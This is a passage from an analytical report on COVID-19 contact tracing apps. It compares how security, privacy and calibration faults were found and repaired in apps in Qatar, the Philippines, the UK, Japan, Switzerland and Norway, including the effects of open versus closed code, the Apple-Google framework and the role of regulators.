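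### Faults found without published code

Qatar's EHTERAZ was a closed, centralised app run by the interior ministry, and the government made it compulsory on 22 May 2020. The day before, Amnesty International (2020) had found that anyone could retrieve users' personal details from its server. The app displayed a coloured QR code showing whether its user was healthy, in quarantine, suspected of having the virus or infected. To fetch this code, it sent the server the user's national identity number, and the server required no password or other proof of identity. Because the numbers follow a regular format, an attacker could have generated every possible one and collected data on more than a million people, including their names, health status and where they had been told to isolate.

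Claudio Guarnieri, who led Amnesty's security team, said that anyone with the skill to analyse Qatar's app could have worked out how it communicated with the server (Rajagopalan, *A Security Flaw In Qatar's Contact Tracing App Exposed Hundreds Of Thousands*). The authorities removed the names and locations within a day of Amnesty's report and added an authentication step two days later. Amnesty could not verify that the new protection was strong enough.

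The Philippine system COVID-KAYA is the best-documented case of this kind, although it was a reporting tool for health workers rather than a contact tracing app. Citizen Lab's *Unmasked* (2020), from a research group at the University of Toronto, describes two faults. On the website, a visitor who entered a wrong password saw an error message but could still open restricted pages, which listed the names of more than 30,000 health workers. The Android app contained an administrator's username and password in a file that anyone could extract.

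The developers repaired the website within a week of the first report, on 18 August 2020. The Android fault, which Citizen Lab reported on 14 September, took much longer to fix. A new version at the end of that month removed the password from one file but left it in another, and the password still worked. The version of 27 October removed every copy, and by 29 October the password no longer worked.

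Citizen Lab also found signs that someone else may have gained access before its researchers did. A setting in the administrator's profile contained text resembling an attempt to attack the database, which the researchers had not entered. They did not establish whether patients' records were exposed, because they stopped investigating once they knew that the health workers' names were real.

Analysis of a closed app can also reveal what it collects. Citizen Lab's *Unmasked II* (2020) found that Indonesia's PeduliLindungi linked users' locations to their names and phone numbers. But Fundación Karisma's *Report on the privacy risks of Covid 19Software* (2021) found that only three of the apps it examined had published code, and that most used obfuscation and similar techniques that made it hard to confirm whether certain behaviour was present. An analyst who does not see an app send someone's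 location therefore cannot be sure that it never does.

### Comparing the cases

The table gives the code's status when outsiders first reported each fault. Repair times are in days, measured from the report until users had a working repair, or until the last date the fault was known to be open.

| App | Code status | Finder | Fault | Days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corona-Warn-App, Germany | App and server public | GitHub Security Lab | Attacker could run programs on the server | 6 |
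| COVIDSafe, Australia | Unpublished | Culnane, McMurtry, Merkel and Teague | iPhones kept using expired identifiers | Still open after 28 |
| COVIDSafe, Australia | Unpublished | Tiu and Mussared | Attacker could track a phone even after its owner deleted the app | Still open after 20 |
| StopCovid, France | Public | Leurent | App uploaded more contacts than announced | Changed in a later version |
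| Aarogya Setu, India | Unpublished | Outside researchers | Numerous security bugs | Unknown |
| EHTERAZ, Qatar | Unpublished | Amnesty International | Server gave out personal data for any identity number | 1 to remove data, 3 to add authentication |
| COVID-KAYA website, Philippines | Unpublished | Citizen Lab | Failed login still gave access | 7 at most |
| COVID-KAYA Android app, Philippines | Unpublished | Citizen Lab | App contained an administrator's password | 43 |

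The fastest and slowest completed repairs were both to closed systems. There are too few cases to conclude much about open code in general from repair times, which also depended on the work involved and how those responsible responded. Qatar's officials could change their own server overnight, and they acted within a day. COVID-KAYA's Philippine developers had to release a new version of the app, and although they replied promptly, they left the password in place.

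Nor does the number of faults found reveal which code was safer. That number depends on two things:

- faults found = faults present × share of them that outsiders find

An app with more known faults may still have fewer undiscovered ones. Suppose an open app has 10 faults and outsiders find 60% of them, while a closed app has 30 and outsiders find 10%. Outsiders would then know of six faults in the open app and three in the closed one, leaving four undiscovered in the open app and 27 in the closed one. With other numbers, the closed app could be safer. Nobody knows the real values for any of these apps. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because attackers do not announce what they find and developers often repair faults quietly.

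Outsiders could find an unprotected server in Qatar and a password inside a Philippine app without published code, because both were visible to anyone who examined the apps and their traffic. The German flaw was in code that ran only on a server. A skilled outsider might have found it by sending strange country names to the live system, but that would have meant attacking a public health service. Because the code was published, GitHub could find the flaw and test it on a copy.

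Publishing an app's code adds less than publishing a server's, because outsiders can already recover much of the app's code by decompiling it. Attackers can do this as well as researchers can, so keeping the app's code secret gives only modest protection, which weakens the usual argument for secrecy. Neither group can easily get the server's code if it is withheld.

The Australian agency told InnovationAus that it was withholding the server code to protect Australians' privacy (*App server code needed for transparency*). Teague replied, "If it isn't broken, they don't need to keep it secret." This is too simple, because Teague also thought that the server code almost certainly contained bugs, and if it had been published, an attacker might have found one first. But Mussared and McMurtry pointed out that secrecy prevented outsiders from checking whether the server's cryptography did what the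 privacy policy promised. They noted that researchers had previously found insecure cryptography in Australian state governments' systems by reading the source code.

Thönnes (2021), in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps in the EU*, argues that governments should publish code so that independent experts can find flaws early. Whether this makes people safer depends on whether the experts find a flaw before attackers do, and on how quickly the operator repairs it. In Germany, the developers corrected the public code four days before they corrected the live server. During those four days, anyone who followed the project could have read the correction, worked out the flaw and attacked the still-vulnerable server. Aszodi and colleagues reported in May 2021 that nobody had detected a security breach in the German system. The developers could have avoided the risk by updating the server before publishing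 the correction.

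## How alerts were calculated, and two failures that open code did not prevent

Most faults that outsiders reported in these apps concerned security or privacy. An app without such faults can still fail to warn the right people, because its warnings depend on a short calculation and a few numbers that its operators choose. In September 2020 the operators in England and Wales got one of those numbers wrong, and so did those in Japan, although the code of both apps was public.

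### The risk score

Apps on the Apple-Google framework used variants of one formula:

- risk score = duration × distance weight × infectiousness weight

The phone warns its user if the score reaches the risk threshold. According to the NHS's *Risk-scoring algorithm* (2020), the NHS COVID-19 app counted time within a metre of the infected person in full and divided time spent farther away by the square of the distance in metres. Fifteen minutes at two metres therefore counted as much as three and three-quarter minutes at one metre.

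The infectiousness weight depends on the day of the encounter. Fraser (2023), the Oxford epidemiologist who led the app's scientific advisers, gives it as 2.5 from two days before the infected person's symptoms began until three days after, 1 from the fourth day to the ninth, and 0 at any other time. Dividing these weights by 2.5, to get 1, 0.4 and 0, produces the same alerts if the threshold is also divided by 2.5. Suppose Anna and Ben, the two strangers on the train, sat a metre apart for 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) on the day before Ben's symptoms began. Using the rescaled weights, the score is 1,200. If they had met six days after his symptoms began, it would be 480.

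Briers (2021), in *NHS COVID-19 app*, lists five factors in the formula, one of which could account for a user's vaccination. At that time the team had set this factor to 1, so it had no effect on the result.

Choosing the threshold is a policy decision, because a lower one reaches more infected people but also sends more healthy people into quarantine. Many health authorities treated 15 minutes within two metres as risky. Sattler and colleagues (2020) give the same limit in *Risk estimation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission from bluetooth low energy measurements*. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023) point out in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts* that the evidence for it was thin.

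### Signal strength as a stand-in for distance

A phone can time an encounter, but it has to estimate the distance from the signal's attenuation, which is the transmission power minus the power received, in decibels. In open space, attenuation grows by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, but bodies absorb the signal and metal reflects it. An error of 10 decibels is enough to make a phone two metres away appear to be 0.6 or 6 metres away.

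Douglas Leith and Stephen Farrell, computer scientists at Trinity College Dublin, tested the framework on public transport, where manual tracers have the most trouble finding contacts. According to CONNECT, an Irish research centre, they were also helping Ireland's health service test its planned app.

*Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection* (2021) reports an experiment in which up to five volunteers at a time sat on a parked double-decker bus for 15 minutes. All 60 pairs of positions were within two metres, so an ideal app would have produced a warning for each. The rule in Switzerland's app produced none. A simpler rule, with a generous attenuation limit of 70 decibels, detected 5% of the pairs, or 8% if it required only 10 minutes. When volunteers swapped seats, the attenuation between the same two seats could change by 10 decibels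 in either direction.

Nobody on the bus sat more than two metres from anyone else, so the test could not measure false alarms. Leith and Farrell (2020) filled that gap in a tram study with almost the same title. Seven people with identical Google phones sat up to five metres apart during three 15-minute sessions and changed seats in between. About half of the 108 pairs were within two metres. Leith and Farrell then applied three countries' rules to the recorded signals:

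| App | What the rule counted | Time needed | Pairs within 2 m detected | Pairs beyond 2 m wrongly detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Time below 50 dB in full, 50–55 dB at half | Over 15 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| Germany | Time below 55 dB in full, 55–63 dB at half | Over 10 minutes | 9% | 9% |
| Italy | Time below 73 dB in full | Over 15 minutes | About 50% | About 50% |

The paper's abstract also gives zero for Germany, but that result assumes a 15-minute limit, and the German app used 10 minutes. Under every rule, people sitting far apart were as likely to trigger a warning as people sitting close together, so the apps did no better than picking passengers at random. Italy's limit was close to 75 decibels, the point at which these phones lost each other's signal, so its rule counted almost everyone in range.

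The tests were small, and their conditions were demanding for the apps. Each session lasted 15 minutes, exactly the Swiss and Italian threshold for an alert, and the phones scanned only about every four minutes, so one weak reading could change a result. All the phones used on the tram were the same Android model. The method needed 34 queries, but Apple allowed testers only 15 a day per phone.

Google also recalibrated its software between the versions used in the two tests. Judging by the conversion formulas in the two papers, the newer version calculated an attenuation 12 decibels lower for the same received signal on this phone model. A national limit of 55 decibels therefore covered weaker signals than before, even though no health ministry had changed its settings.

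Evidence from real use is more favourable. Ferretti and colleagues analysed seven million contacts whom the NHS COVID-19 app warned between April 2021 and February 2022, 240,000 of whom later reported a positive test. The app divided each encounter into windows of at most 30 minutes and scored each one. On the researchers' scale, a score of 1 means 15 minutes at two metres from someone of standard infectiousness. The probability that a window led to a reported infection rose almost exactly in proportion to its score, by 0.3 percentage points per unit.

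Both findings can be true. The duration of an encounter predicted infection better than proximity did, and a phone can time an encounter fairly well even where reflections distort its estimate of distance. By then the British app also had a better method of estimating distance than the fixed limits tested in Dublin. In addition, a score can rank millions of encounters sensibly even if it cannot distinguish one tram passenger from another. However, several of the researchers had helped design the score. They also had data only on people the app had warned, so their study cannot show how many infections the app missed.

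### England and Wales: the threshold that stayed at 900

The developers of the NHS COVID-19 app added the infectiousness weight when the app launched nationally on 24 September 2020. The weight lowered the scores of encounters away from the peak of infectiousness, so the team had planned to cut the risk threshold from 900 to 180 at the same time, but did not do so. The health department disclosed this on 29 October in a blog post, *How the NHS COVID-19 app is making the most of cutting-edge...* (2020). That day's update set the threshold to 120 rather than 180 because the app could now estimate distance better.

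The table shows how many minutes a user had to spend within a metre of an infected person before the app sent a warning. At two metres, each figure is four times as high.

| Risk threshold | Infectiousness weight of 1 | Infectiousness weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 (in force by mistake) | 15 | 37.5 |
| 180 (planned) | 3 | 7.5 |
| 120 (from 29 October) | 2 | 5 |

These figures are only a rough illustration of the size of the error. They use Fraser's weights, rescaled so that the higher one is 1, and the distance rule that the NHS published in October. The blog post gives no weights for the launch version. It states only that infectiousness was highest on the day symptoms began and fell on either side of it. The planned cut in the threshold to a fifth suggests that some weights were well below 0.4, because a 15-minute encounter at close range reaches 180 with a weight of 0.2.

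Anna's score of 480 would have triggered a warning under the planned threshold but not under the actual one. Longer encounters may not have triggered one either. If the launch version already scored windows of at most 30 minutes separately, as the app did later, a window with a weight of 0.4 could score at most 30 × 60 × 0.4 = 720, which is still below the actual threshold. Someone could then have spent a whole day beside an infected housemate without receiving a warning.

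The department expected the update to increase the number of people the app told to isolate, and Fraser reports that the app's effect on the epidemic changed in line with its sensitivity. Some of that change may have come from the better distance estimates rather than the forgotten threshold.

The blog post does not say who found the error or when. The New European, citing a *Sunday Times* report, quoted a government source who called the number of warnings "shockingly low". It also said that officials had left the problem unfixed for more than a month although they had the software to fix it. If that is right, the delay occurred within the department. The newspaper added that Android users were worst affected, which a wrong threshold alone would not explain.

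It is also unclear whether outsiders could have found the error. The developers were open about their method, and *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app* (Briers, Charalambides and Holmes, 2020) had explained the score of the earlier, abandoned NHS app in May. But the official description of the new score, updated on the day of the repair, gives no value for the threshold or the weights. In Germany and Italy the operators kept such settings on a server, and Leith and Farrell had to download them to learn what the apps did. Someone who obtained the British threshold this way would have seen 900, which looks right because it is 15 minutes in seconds. To recognise the mistake, they would have had to work out how the new weight affected the scores or know that the team had planned to use 180.

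Even the published description may not have matched the app. According to it, the app added up all of a day's encounters with the same infected person. But Ferretti and colleagues write that the app warned a user only if a single exposure window exceeded the threshold. Either the developers changed the method between October 2020 and April 2021, or the description was wrong.

Another problem probably helped hide the error. Apple and Google's software notified users of a "possible exposure" whenever the app checked an encounter with an infected person, even if the app then judged the risk low. Many users found these messages confusing, and from 13 October the app sent a second message telling them they didn't need to do anything. Some of those people had presumably scored between 180 and 900 and should have received a real warning.

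The department's press release, *NHS COVID-19 app updates across England and Wales*, presented the lower threshold as a response to rising infections and as part of an update that made the app more accurate. It did not mention the mistake. Readers had to follow a link to the blog post to learn that the threshold should have been lower from the start.

### Japan: a score that could not reach the threshold

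Japan's COCOA app, which the health ministry released on 19 June 2020, at first sent too many warnings. A programming mistake made it notify users after any recorded contact with an infected person, even one that lasted three minutes within a metre. iPhone users who opened the app after a notification saw a message that it had found no contact. From August, anyone notified could be tested at public expense, so the mistake burdened local health centres, and very few of the people who came were infected.

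The ministry's own staff later investigated what happened next, interviewing 33 people and taking advice from outside IT specialists. According to the ministry's inquiry report (April 2021), the developers tried to stop the excess warnings with version 1.1.4, which reached Android phones on 28 September. From then on, the app was to warn a user only if the risk score exceeded 21. COCOA used an early version of the Apple-Google framework, in which the phone's own software calculated the score from weights that health authorities set, as described in Apple's *Exposure Risk Value Calculation in ExposureNotification Version 1*. The score was a product of four values:

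- risk score = transmission value × duration value × days value × signal value

Japan had decided not to use the transmission value and left its setting at the default, 0. The developers expected the phone's software to convert this to 7. iPhones did, but Android phones converted it to 1. To trigger an alert, the other three values therefore had to multiply to more than 3 on an iPhone and more than 21 on an Android phone. COCOA's settings made a result above 21 impossible, so after 28 September no Android phone running the new version could warn its user of an exposure. Android phones made up an estimated 31% of the phones using the app.

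Before the release, one of the government's part-time IT advisers checked the source code line by line and found the changes correct. The app did compare the score with 21 as intended, but the fault arose from how Google's software handled a zero, and that software was not part of COCOA's published code. The adviser told the inquiry that both companies had said their versions did not differ. Another adviser later reread the project's early documents and concluded that he could not have found the fault himself.

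An end-to-end test would have revealed it. Such a test registers a pretend infection, sends it through the servers and checks that a nearby phone displays a warning. The team had nowhere to run one, because a trial on the live system might have sent false data to phones across the country. The adviser and the contractors knew that releasing the update without this test was risky, but health centres were pressing for relief and the adviser approved the release. The inquiry found the decision understandable but judged that the team could have used simulated servers to check at least the last steps.

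The test environment was ready on 12 October. The contractors ran an end-to-end test when they set it up, but they lowered the threshold from 21 to 1 to get warnings more easily, which removed the condition that was failing. They did not repeat the test with the real threshold. The next few updates did not change the warning function, so the team also released those without an end-to-end test.

One official noticed in October that notifications had fallen. He took this as a sign that the update had worked, because it was meant to reduce them. Few users complained that a warning had not arrived, and managers blamed most of those complaints on user error. The app could not send technical logs until December, because its designers had left that function out to protect privacy.

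On 25 November someone reported on GitHub, where the ministry had published the code since 1 September, that the Android app did not detect contacts or warn users. The report reached almost everyone who might have acted on it, or could have done:

- Officials at the ministry regarded GitHub as a way of showing the code to the public and did not expect to answer individual comments. In September they had asked the contractors to manage the reports there, a task missing from the original contract.
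- The subcontractor that maintained the app copied the report into a list on 4 December. Staff who were not engineers did the copying, and the company thought that someone else would decide what was urgent.
- The main contractor believed it had asked that subcontractor to judge how important each report was.
- Another subcontractor, which helped to manage the project, read the report when it appeared. It dismissed the report because it did not believe that Android phones could behave differently from iPhones.
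- A third government adviser looked at GitHub from time to time, but understood that the project would not act on what people posted there. He told the inquiry that colleagues treated the comments like notes in a suggestion box, although the whole world could read them.

The contractors finally tested real phones in January 2021, after complaints on social media and in the press that warnings were not arriving. They told Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare on 25 January that Android phones might be failing, and identified the cause two days later. The ministry and the contractors did not establish until 28 January that this was the fault described on GitHub two months earlier. The minister announced the fault on 3 February, and the ministry released a repaired version on 18 February, this time after an end-to-end test. In a one-page summary, *Android版の接触確認アプリの不具合について*, the ministry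 also advised Android users to restart their phones regularly.

### Visible, noticed, repaired

The Japanese fault lasted 143 days. An outsider reported it on GitHub after 58 days, the contractors told the ministry that something was wrong 61 days later, and the repair came 24 days after that. The GitHub report probably did not bring the repair forward, because the contractors began their tests in response to the complaints in January.

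Corona-Warn-App's developers repaired their live server within six days, but they had heard directly from a professional security team that could show what an attacker might do. COCOA's developers received a comment on a public page that no engineer was assigned to read. According to the ministry's summary of the inquiry, this happened because roles were unclear and each company believed another was dealing with the reports.

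In England and Wales, the wrong threshold was in force for 35 days. No public record shows when anyone noticed it, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials were slow to find the mistake or slow to correct it. The Japanese inquiry was not independent, but it published enough dates to distinguish between these two delays.

Both faults also stayed hidden because they suppressed warnings. People who receive needless warnings complain, which is how Japan's health ministry learned of the excess notifications and why the British team dealt with the "possible exposure" messages. People who don't receive a warning they should have received usually don't know it. Operators have to look for such failures themselves, for instance by comparing the number of warnings per infected user with the number they expected. People inside both projects knew that warnings were few, but the Japanese official who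 noticed the drop had no expected figure to compare it with, so he mistook a total failure on Android for a success.

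## The Apple-Google software and proof that an app matches its published code

COCOA's Android fault arose in Google's software, which people reading the app's published code could not see. Every app on the Apple-Google framework relied on software outside its own published code, and Apple's Bluetooth restrictions made the framework hard to avoid. Publishing an app's code also did not prove that the program people installed had been built from it.

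### How much of the framework was public

Android is open source, but Google put its version of the framework into Google Play Services, a closed program that also provides location, advertising and analytics to other apps. Leith and Farrell explain in *Contact Tracing App Privacy* (2020) that phones can run Android without Play Services, as is common in China, but the national apps did not work on those phones.

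The Apple-Google framework had no public source code until at least 21 July 2020, according to *The Dark Side of SwissCovid* (2020), a repost of an analysis by Vaudenay and Vuagnoux. By then at least eight European countries had released apps that depended on it. An excerpt of the code appeared later, according to *SwissCovid in the Perspective of Its Goals* (Vaudenay and Vuagnoux, 2022). An excerpt can show how a function is meant to work, but nobody can compile the whole program from it and compare the result with the copy on a phone.

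### What Google Play Services sent

Outsiders can still watch what a closed program does. In July 2020 Leith and Farrell installed nine national apps on a Google Pixel 2 to find out what data left the phone and which program sent it. They routed the phone's traffic through a laptop that stood in for each destination server, decrypted the data, recorded it and passed it on. Apps normally reject such a connection because they check the server's certificate, so the researchers altered the software on the phone to skip the check. Most of this work was on Google Play Services, because Google had obfuscated its code.

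They also switched off every other Google app and setting they could find, so their results show roughly the least data a user would have sent.

| Software | Data that identified the phone or its user | Connections when idle |
|---|---|---|
| Apps of Austria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland | None found | At most about 4 a day |
| Polish app | Hardware serial number and an app identifier, sent to Google | Several a day |
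| Irish app | Hardware serial number, sent to Google; a token that linked the phone's requests, sent to the health service | About every 2 hours |
| Latvian app | Advertising identifier, sent to Google with records of how people used the app | Fairly frequent |
| Google Play Services | Phone number, email address, and serial numbers of the phone and SIM card, sent to Google | Every 17.5 to 25 minutes on average |

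Play Services therefore contacted Google between 58 and 82 times a day. Each connection revealed the phone's internet address, which gives a rough location, so Google could have tracked the phone's movements. Leith and Farrell did not show that Google did this. Google confirmed to them that users could stop the connections only by disabling Play Services, which would also have disabled contact tracing. It replied that such data collection was "an industry practice" and that its support pages explained how to turn off parts of it. When the researchers tried the setting, it stopped reports about the contact tracing function, but the phone still sent Google the phone number and the SIM card's serial number.

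For most Android users this was not a new loss of privacy, because Play Services already ran on their phones. The identifiers also identified the phone and its owner, not the people nearby. Leith and Farrell anticipated this objection. They answered that governments were now urging whole populations to use the software, and that many users and even developers probably didn't know what it sent. Their measurements are good evidence of what one Android phone transmitted, but Leith and Farrell did not examine iPhones. They also never pressed the button to report an infection, because that could have disrupted a live health service.

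The study also found that health authorities had typically published an assessment of their own app's privacy risks, but that no such document existed for the Apple-Google part. Leith pointed out in Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers question Google Play component of COVID tracker apps* (2020) that this part did most of the apps' work. The researchers asked for equal scrutiny of both parts and for a "quiet mode" in which Play Services would send less data.

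### Contact identifiers in Android's logs

In February 2021, while testing the framework under a contract with the US Department of Homeland Security, the app-privacy firm AppCensus found a fault that directly affected contact data. Android phones keep a system log, a running record that helps developers trace crashes. According to AppCensus' *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data*, Google's software wrote to this log every identifier that a phone broadcast or received, and recorded the sending phone's current Bluetooth address next to each received identifier.

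Android has barred ordinary apps from reading the system log since 2012. But phone makers, network operators and their commercial partners can preinstall apps that have permission to read it. AppCensus counted 54 such apps on a Xiaomi Redmi Note 9 and 89 on a Samsung Galaxy A11. Both makers mentioned collecting log data in their privacy policies.

Suppose Anna's phone maker collected her log after her train journey with Ben. Once Ben reported his infection, the maker could compute his identifiers from the public list of keys, find them in Anna's log and learn that she had been near an infected person. If Anna later reported an infection herself, the maker could learn that too from the identifiers her phone had broadcast. With logs from many customers, the maker could work out who had met whom, and so assemble the social graph that decentralised storage was supposed to prevent.

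The Bluetooth addresses could also reveal people's movements. Some companies and volunteer projects keep databases of where and when a phone has detected each address. Someone who combined such a database with the logs could trace where Ben had been whenever a logging Android phone was near him. He was at risk even if he had an iPhone, because other people's phones recorded the data. AppCensus found no similar fault in the iPhone version of the framework.

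AppCensus called the fault a programming error, not a weakness of decentralised design. Joel Reardon, its co-founder, said Google only had to delete one line of code to fix it, according to The Markup's *Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private—But It Wasn't* (2021). He had not found any app that collected the contact data, but nobody outside the companies concerned could rule it out, because the logs might already have left the phones.

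Google's response took more than two months:

- On 19 February 2021 Reardon reported the fault to Google's reward programme for security flaws and to Giles Hogben, Android's director of privacy engineering.
- On 25 February Hogben replied that only apps with a special permission could read the log.
- On 12 March the security team wrote that the fault might not be severe enough for a reward.
- On 16 March an automated message confirmed that there would be no reward and said that the team would decide whether to change anything. Reardon heard nothing more.
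- In late April The Markup asked Google for comment. A spokesperson said that the company had "immediately started rolling out a fix", that the update had begun several weeks earlier and that it would be complete within days.

AppCensus published its findings on 27 April, after 67 days, and described the fault as unresolved. Serge Egelman, its other co-founder, said Google had dismissed the firm's concerns until The Markup got in touch. Both accounts could be partly true, because Google may have begun an update without telling the people who had reported the fault. Outsiders could not check when the repair began, because they had neither the program's code nor a public record of changes. The Dutch health ministry suspended warnings from its app, CoronaMelder, for about two days in late April because of the leak.

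Unlike the GitHub report about COCOA, Reardon's report reached the right people at once, but they seem to have judged it minor. Hogben's reply was accurate but did not answer the objection that hundreds of preinstalled apps held the permission. Google's own guidance also warned that third-party apps should not use this permission because log entries can contain private information. *Log*, a later study of Android logging by Lyons, Gamba and colleagues, including Reardon and Egelman, quotes the warning.

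### Rebuilding an app from its code

Ireland's published code left out a security check that the released app performed. The check, called certificate pinning, makes an app accept only a particular server's certificate. This difference made the released app safer than the published code, but another could equally have made it less safe. Leith and Farrell found the difference only because they were testing the app's connections.

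For a build to count as reproducible, according to Mullvad's *Reproducible Builds*, anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions must be able to produce an identical copy, down to the last bit. Outsiders can then compare their own copy of an Android app with the distributed one as follows:

1. The tester notes the version number of the installed app and downloads the source code for that version.
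2. The tester copies the installed program from the phone to a computer.
3. The tester compiles the source code with the same tools and settings that the developers used.
4. The tester sets aside the developer's digital signature, which outsiders cannot create because they do not have the developer's secret key.
5. The tester computes a cryptographic hash of each program and compares the two.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single character produces a completely different number. If two programs have the same hash, they are the same for all practical purposes. If the hashes differ, the tester has to compare the files themselves to find out whether the cause is a hidden function or a trivial detail.

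Trivial details often make a rebuilt app differ from the published one. Compilers may write the time they ran or the name of a folder into the program. *Reproducible Builds*, by F-Droid, a project that distributes free software for Android, notes that the same version of a tool can produce different results on a Mac and on a Linux computer. A successful check covers only one release. In F-Droid's public log for the app HTTP Shortcuts, rebuilds matched six of the eight versions published there between May and December 2025 and failed for the other two.

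App stores also make it harder to check that an app matches its published code. Google Play can assemble a different package for each type of phone, so two people with the same version may have different files. Google can also sign apps on a developer's behalf, and could then in principle distribute an altered copy with a valid signature. One user raised this concern about France's app in *Publish APK in F-Droid and enable deterministic builds*, a request to its developers. The check is harder still on iPhones because Apple encrypts the apps in its store, so a tester first needs a phone without Apple's usual restrictions to get a readable copy.

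The method cannot show what runs on a health authority's server or which AI model a company runs on its own machines.

### The Swiss requirement and its exception

The Swiss parliament passed its rule that the code must be public and the app provably built from it on 19 June 2020, in an urgent amendment that also required the government to publish technical specifications (Bundesversammlung, *Bundesgesetz über die Bekämpfung übertragbarer Krankheiten des Menschen*, 2020).

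The Federal Office of Public Health (Bundesamt für Gesundheit) had to publish the data that technically skilled outsiders would need to check the programs, and it also had to carry out the check itself, according to its explanatory report, *Erläuterungen zur Verordnung über das Proximity-Tracing-System für das Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2* (2021).

The government's ordinance of 24 June 2020, issued five days after the vote, did not list the Apple-Google framework as a component and exempted the functions that the app used through it from the legal requirement on source code. Those functions had to meet all the other legal requirements, and the health office had to satisfy itself that they did, in particular by obtaining assurances from the two companies. If a change to the companies' software broke those other requirements, the government would have to amend the ordinance or stop using the framework.

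The ordinance also exempted Amazon's network, which distributed the list of infected users' keys, and foreign systems that exchanged keys with Switzerland. The health office feared that a small unpublished change in a foreign app, or a failure to prove that the app matched its published code, might otherwise prevent a connection.

Vaudenay and Vuagnoux argued that the government had followed the letter of the law but distorted its intent, because the app itself did little more than download the keys and warn the user. They concluded that parliament had been deceived. The Bundesamt für Gesundheit (Federal Office of Public Health) maintains that legislators knew Apple and Google would not publish their code. The timing supports the health office to some extent, because *Analysis of SwissCovid* (Vaudenay and Vuagnoux, 2020) had publicly described the app's dependence on the companies three days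 before the final vote. That does not show how many members of parliament understood this dependence.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already answered the technical objection in its *Security Issue Submission*, a June 2020 reply to Vaudenay. It argued that "open source" refers to an application and never to the operating system underneath, as with open-source programs for Windows. The NCSC acknowledged that it had not thoroughly tested the framework, but it had compared the app's behaviour with and without the framework and found no added risk to users. It also argued that closer analysis would change little, because companies that wanted to spy on their users could do so at a deeper level of the phone's software.

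The critics correctly replied that on Android the framework was not part of the operating system, and that it carried out the contact tracing protocol itself. The centre's last argument is stronger, since publishing the framework's code would not have stopped a dishonest phone maker, but it applies only to deliberate spying. The log leak was a mistake that exposed data to other companies, and someone reading the code might well have noticed the line responsible. Assurances would not have helped, because Google was already publicly promising that contact data stayed on the phone.

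### Which apps outsiders could check

Switzerland's Android app is the clearest case of a national app that outsiders could check. Its public code repository, DP-3T's *dp3t-app-android-ch*, points to instructions for verifying that the app in Google's store was built from the published code. Instructions are weaker evidence than a public record of successful rebuilds for each release, such as the one F-Droid keeps. They also covered only the app, so even an exact match would not have revealed the line of code outside the app that wrote identifiers to the log.

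The microG project, which writes free substitutes for Google's software, used the published specifications to build an open replacement for the closed Android framework. In December 2020 volunteers combined it with the German app's code and released the resulting app through F-Droid as Corona Contact Tracing Germany. The app exchanged identifiers with the official apps and ran on phones without Google Play Services. Contact tracing on Android therefore did not technically require closed code, but most users still had Google's version, and they could not use the open one to check what Google's was doing.

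## Formal reviews by regulators and appointed experts

Someone who reads an app's code or rebuilds it from source cannot examine the organisation that runs it. A reviewer with privileged access or legal power may be able to inspect the server's settings, see the record of who has looked at users' data and question staff. A regulator can also ask whether a health authority needs the data at all, and in some countries can order it to stop collecting them. Few reviewers of contact tracing apps had all of these powers. In Norway, a group of experts could read the code but only give advice, while a separate regulator could halt the app.

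### What Norway's experts could see

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health released the Smittestopp app on 16 April 2020, after five weeks of development, according to *Smittestopp*, an account from Simula, the research institute that built the app. The app was closed-source. It recorded users' locations by GPS and nearby phones by Bluetooth, and about once an hour sent both kinds of data to a central store, which kept them for up to 30 days. The health institute wanted to trace contacts and also to study how people moved and whether restrictions were working. Users could not agree to one purpose without the other.

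On 4 April the health ministry appointed a group of engineers to judge whether the system handled security and privacy responsibly. According to the group's preliminary report, *Foreløpig rapport for kodegjennomgang av løsning for digital smittesporing av koronaviruset* (Ekspertgruppen for kodegjennomgang, 2020), an industry association suggested the members, and none had ties to the ministry, the health institute or the developer. Arvesen, a member of the group, explains in *The Norwegian Blue* (2020) that it had to write a public report for the ministry and a confidential one for the health institute and the developer on weaknesses they had to correct.

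The experts read the code of the iPhone and Android apps and the finished parts of the server's code. They met the developers daily and saw them make changes in response. They also interviewed the Microsoft staff who had set up the cloud storage, because much of its configuration existed only on the servers, not in code. But they did not receive the full configuration and had no access to the live system or the tools that built the released program, so they could not check whether the data were safe from a dishonest insider. They also could not assess unfinished functions, including the controls on who could see the data, the log of who had seen them and the automatic deletion after 30 days.

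The group reported on 9 April, a week before the launch. It considered the risk of a break-in acceptable but thought it was too easy to falsify data. Each phone also sent other phones a permanent identifier, which might let someone work out a user's identity or infection status. The experts could not recommend a national launch but supported a trial in two municipalities. They also wanted an independent body to audit all access to the data.

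The app was nevertheless available nationwide a week later. The health institute tested warnings in only three municipalities, so it collected data from people elsewhere but could not yet warn them. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021), a study in the *Oslo Law Review*, reports that the app gathered nine billion GPS positions in three weeks and that nobody used them.

In its final report on 18 May, the group concluded that the system handled neither security nor privacy responsibly. One fault was that when users deleted their data, the system also deleted the record of who had looked at them. The experts acknowledged that central storage made tracing more accurate and that few good alternatives had existed when the project began. They recommended letting users choose between the two purposes, collecting less data and publishing as much of the code as possible. They wrote that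 replacing the permanent identifier might have changed their verdict on security, but that privacy required larger changes (quoted in Science Norway's *Norway’s coronavirus tracing app halted by Data Protection Authority*).

The developer publicly dismissed several of these recommendations as the members' own views on familiar political debates. It was partly right, because reading code cannot settle whether a health authority should collect location data. That question was for the regulator, which was already considering it.

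### Why the regulator stepped in

Norway's data protection authority could demand documents from the health institute and, under the EU's data protection law (GDPR), ban it from processing personal data. On 12 June it gave notice of a temporary ban. It had not finished examining the app's security. According to Datatilsynet's *Varsel om vedtak om midlertidig forbud mot å behandle personopplysninger* (2020), the notice itself, the authority acted because the app's benefits did not justify the intrusion:

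- Just under 14% of people over 16 were actively using the app, while the health institute's target was 60% of the population.
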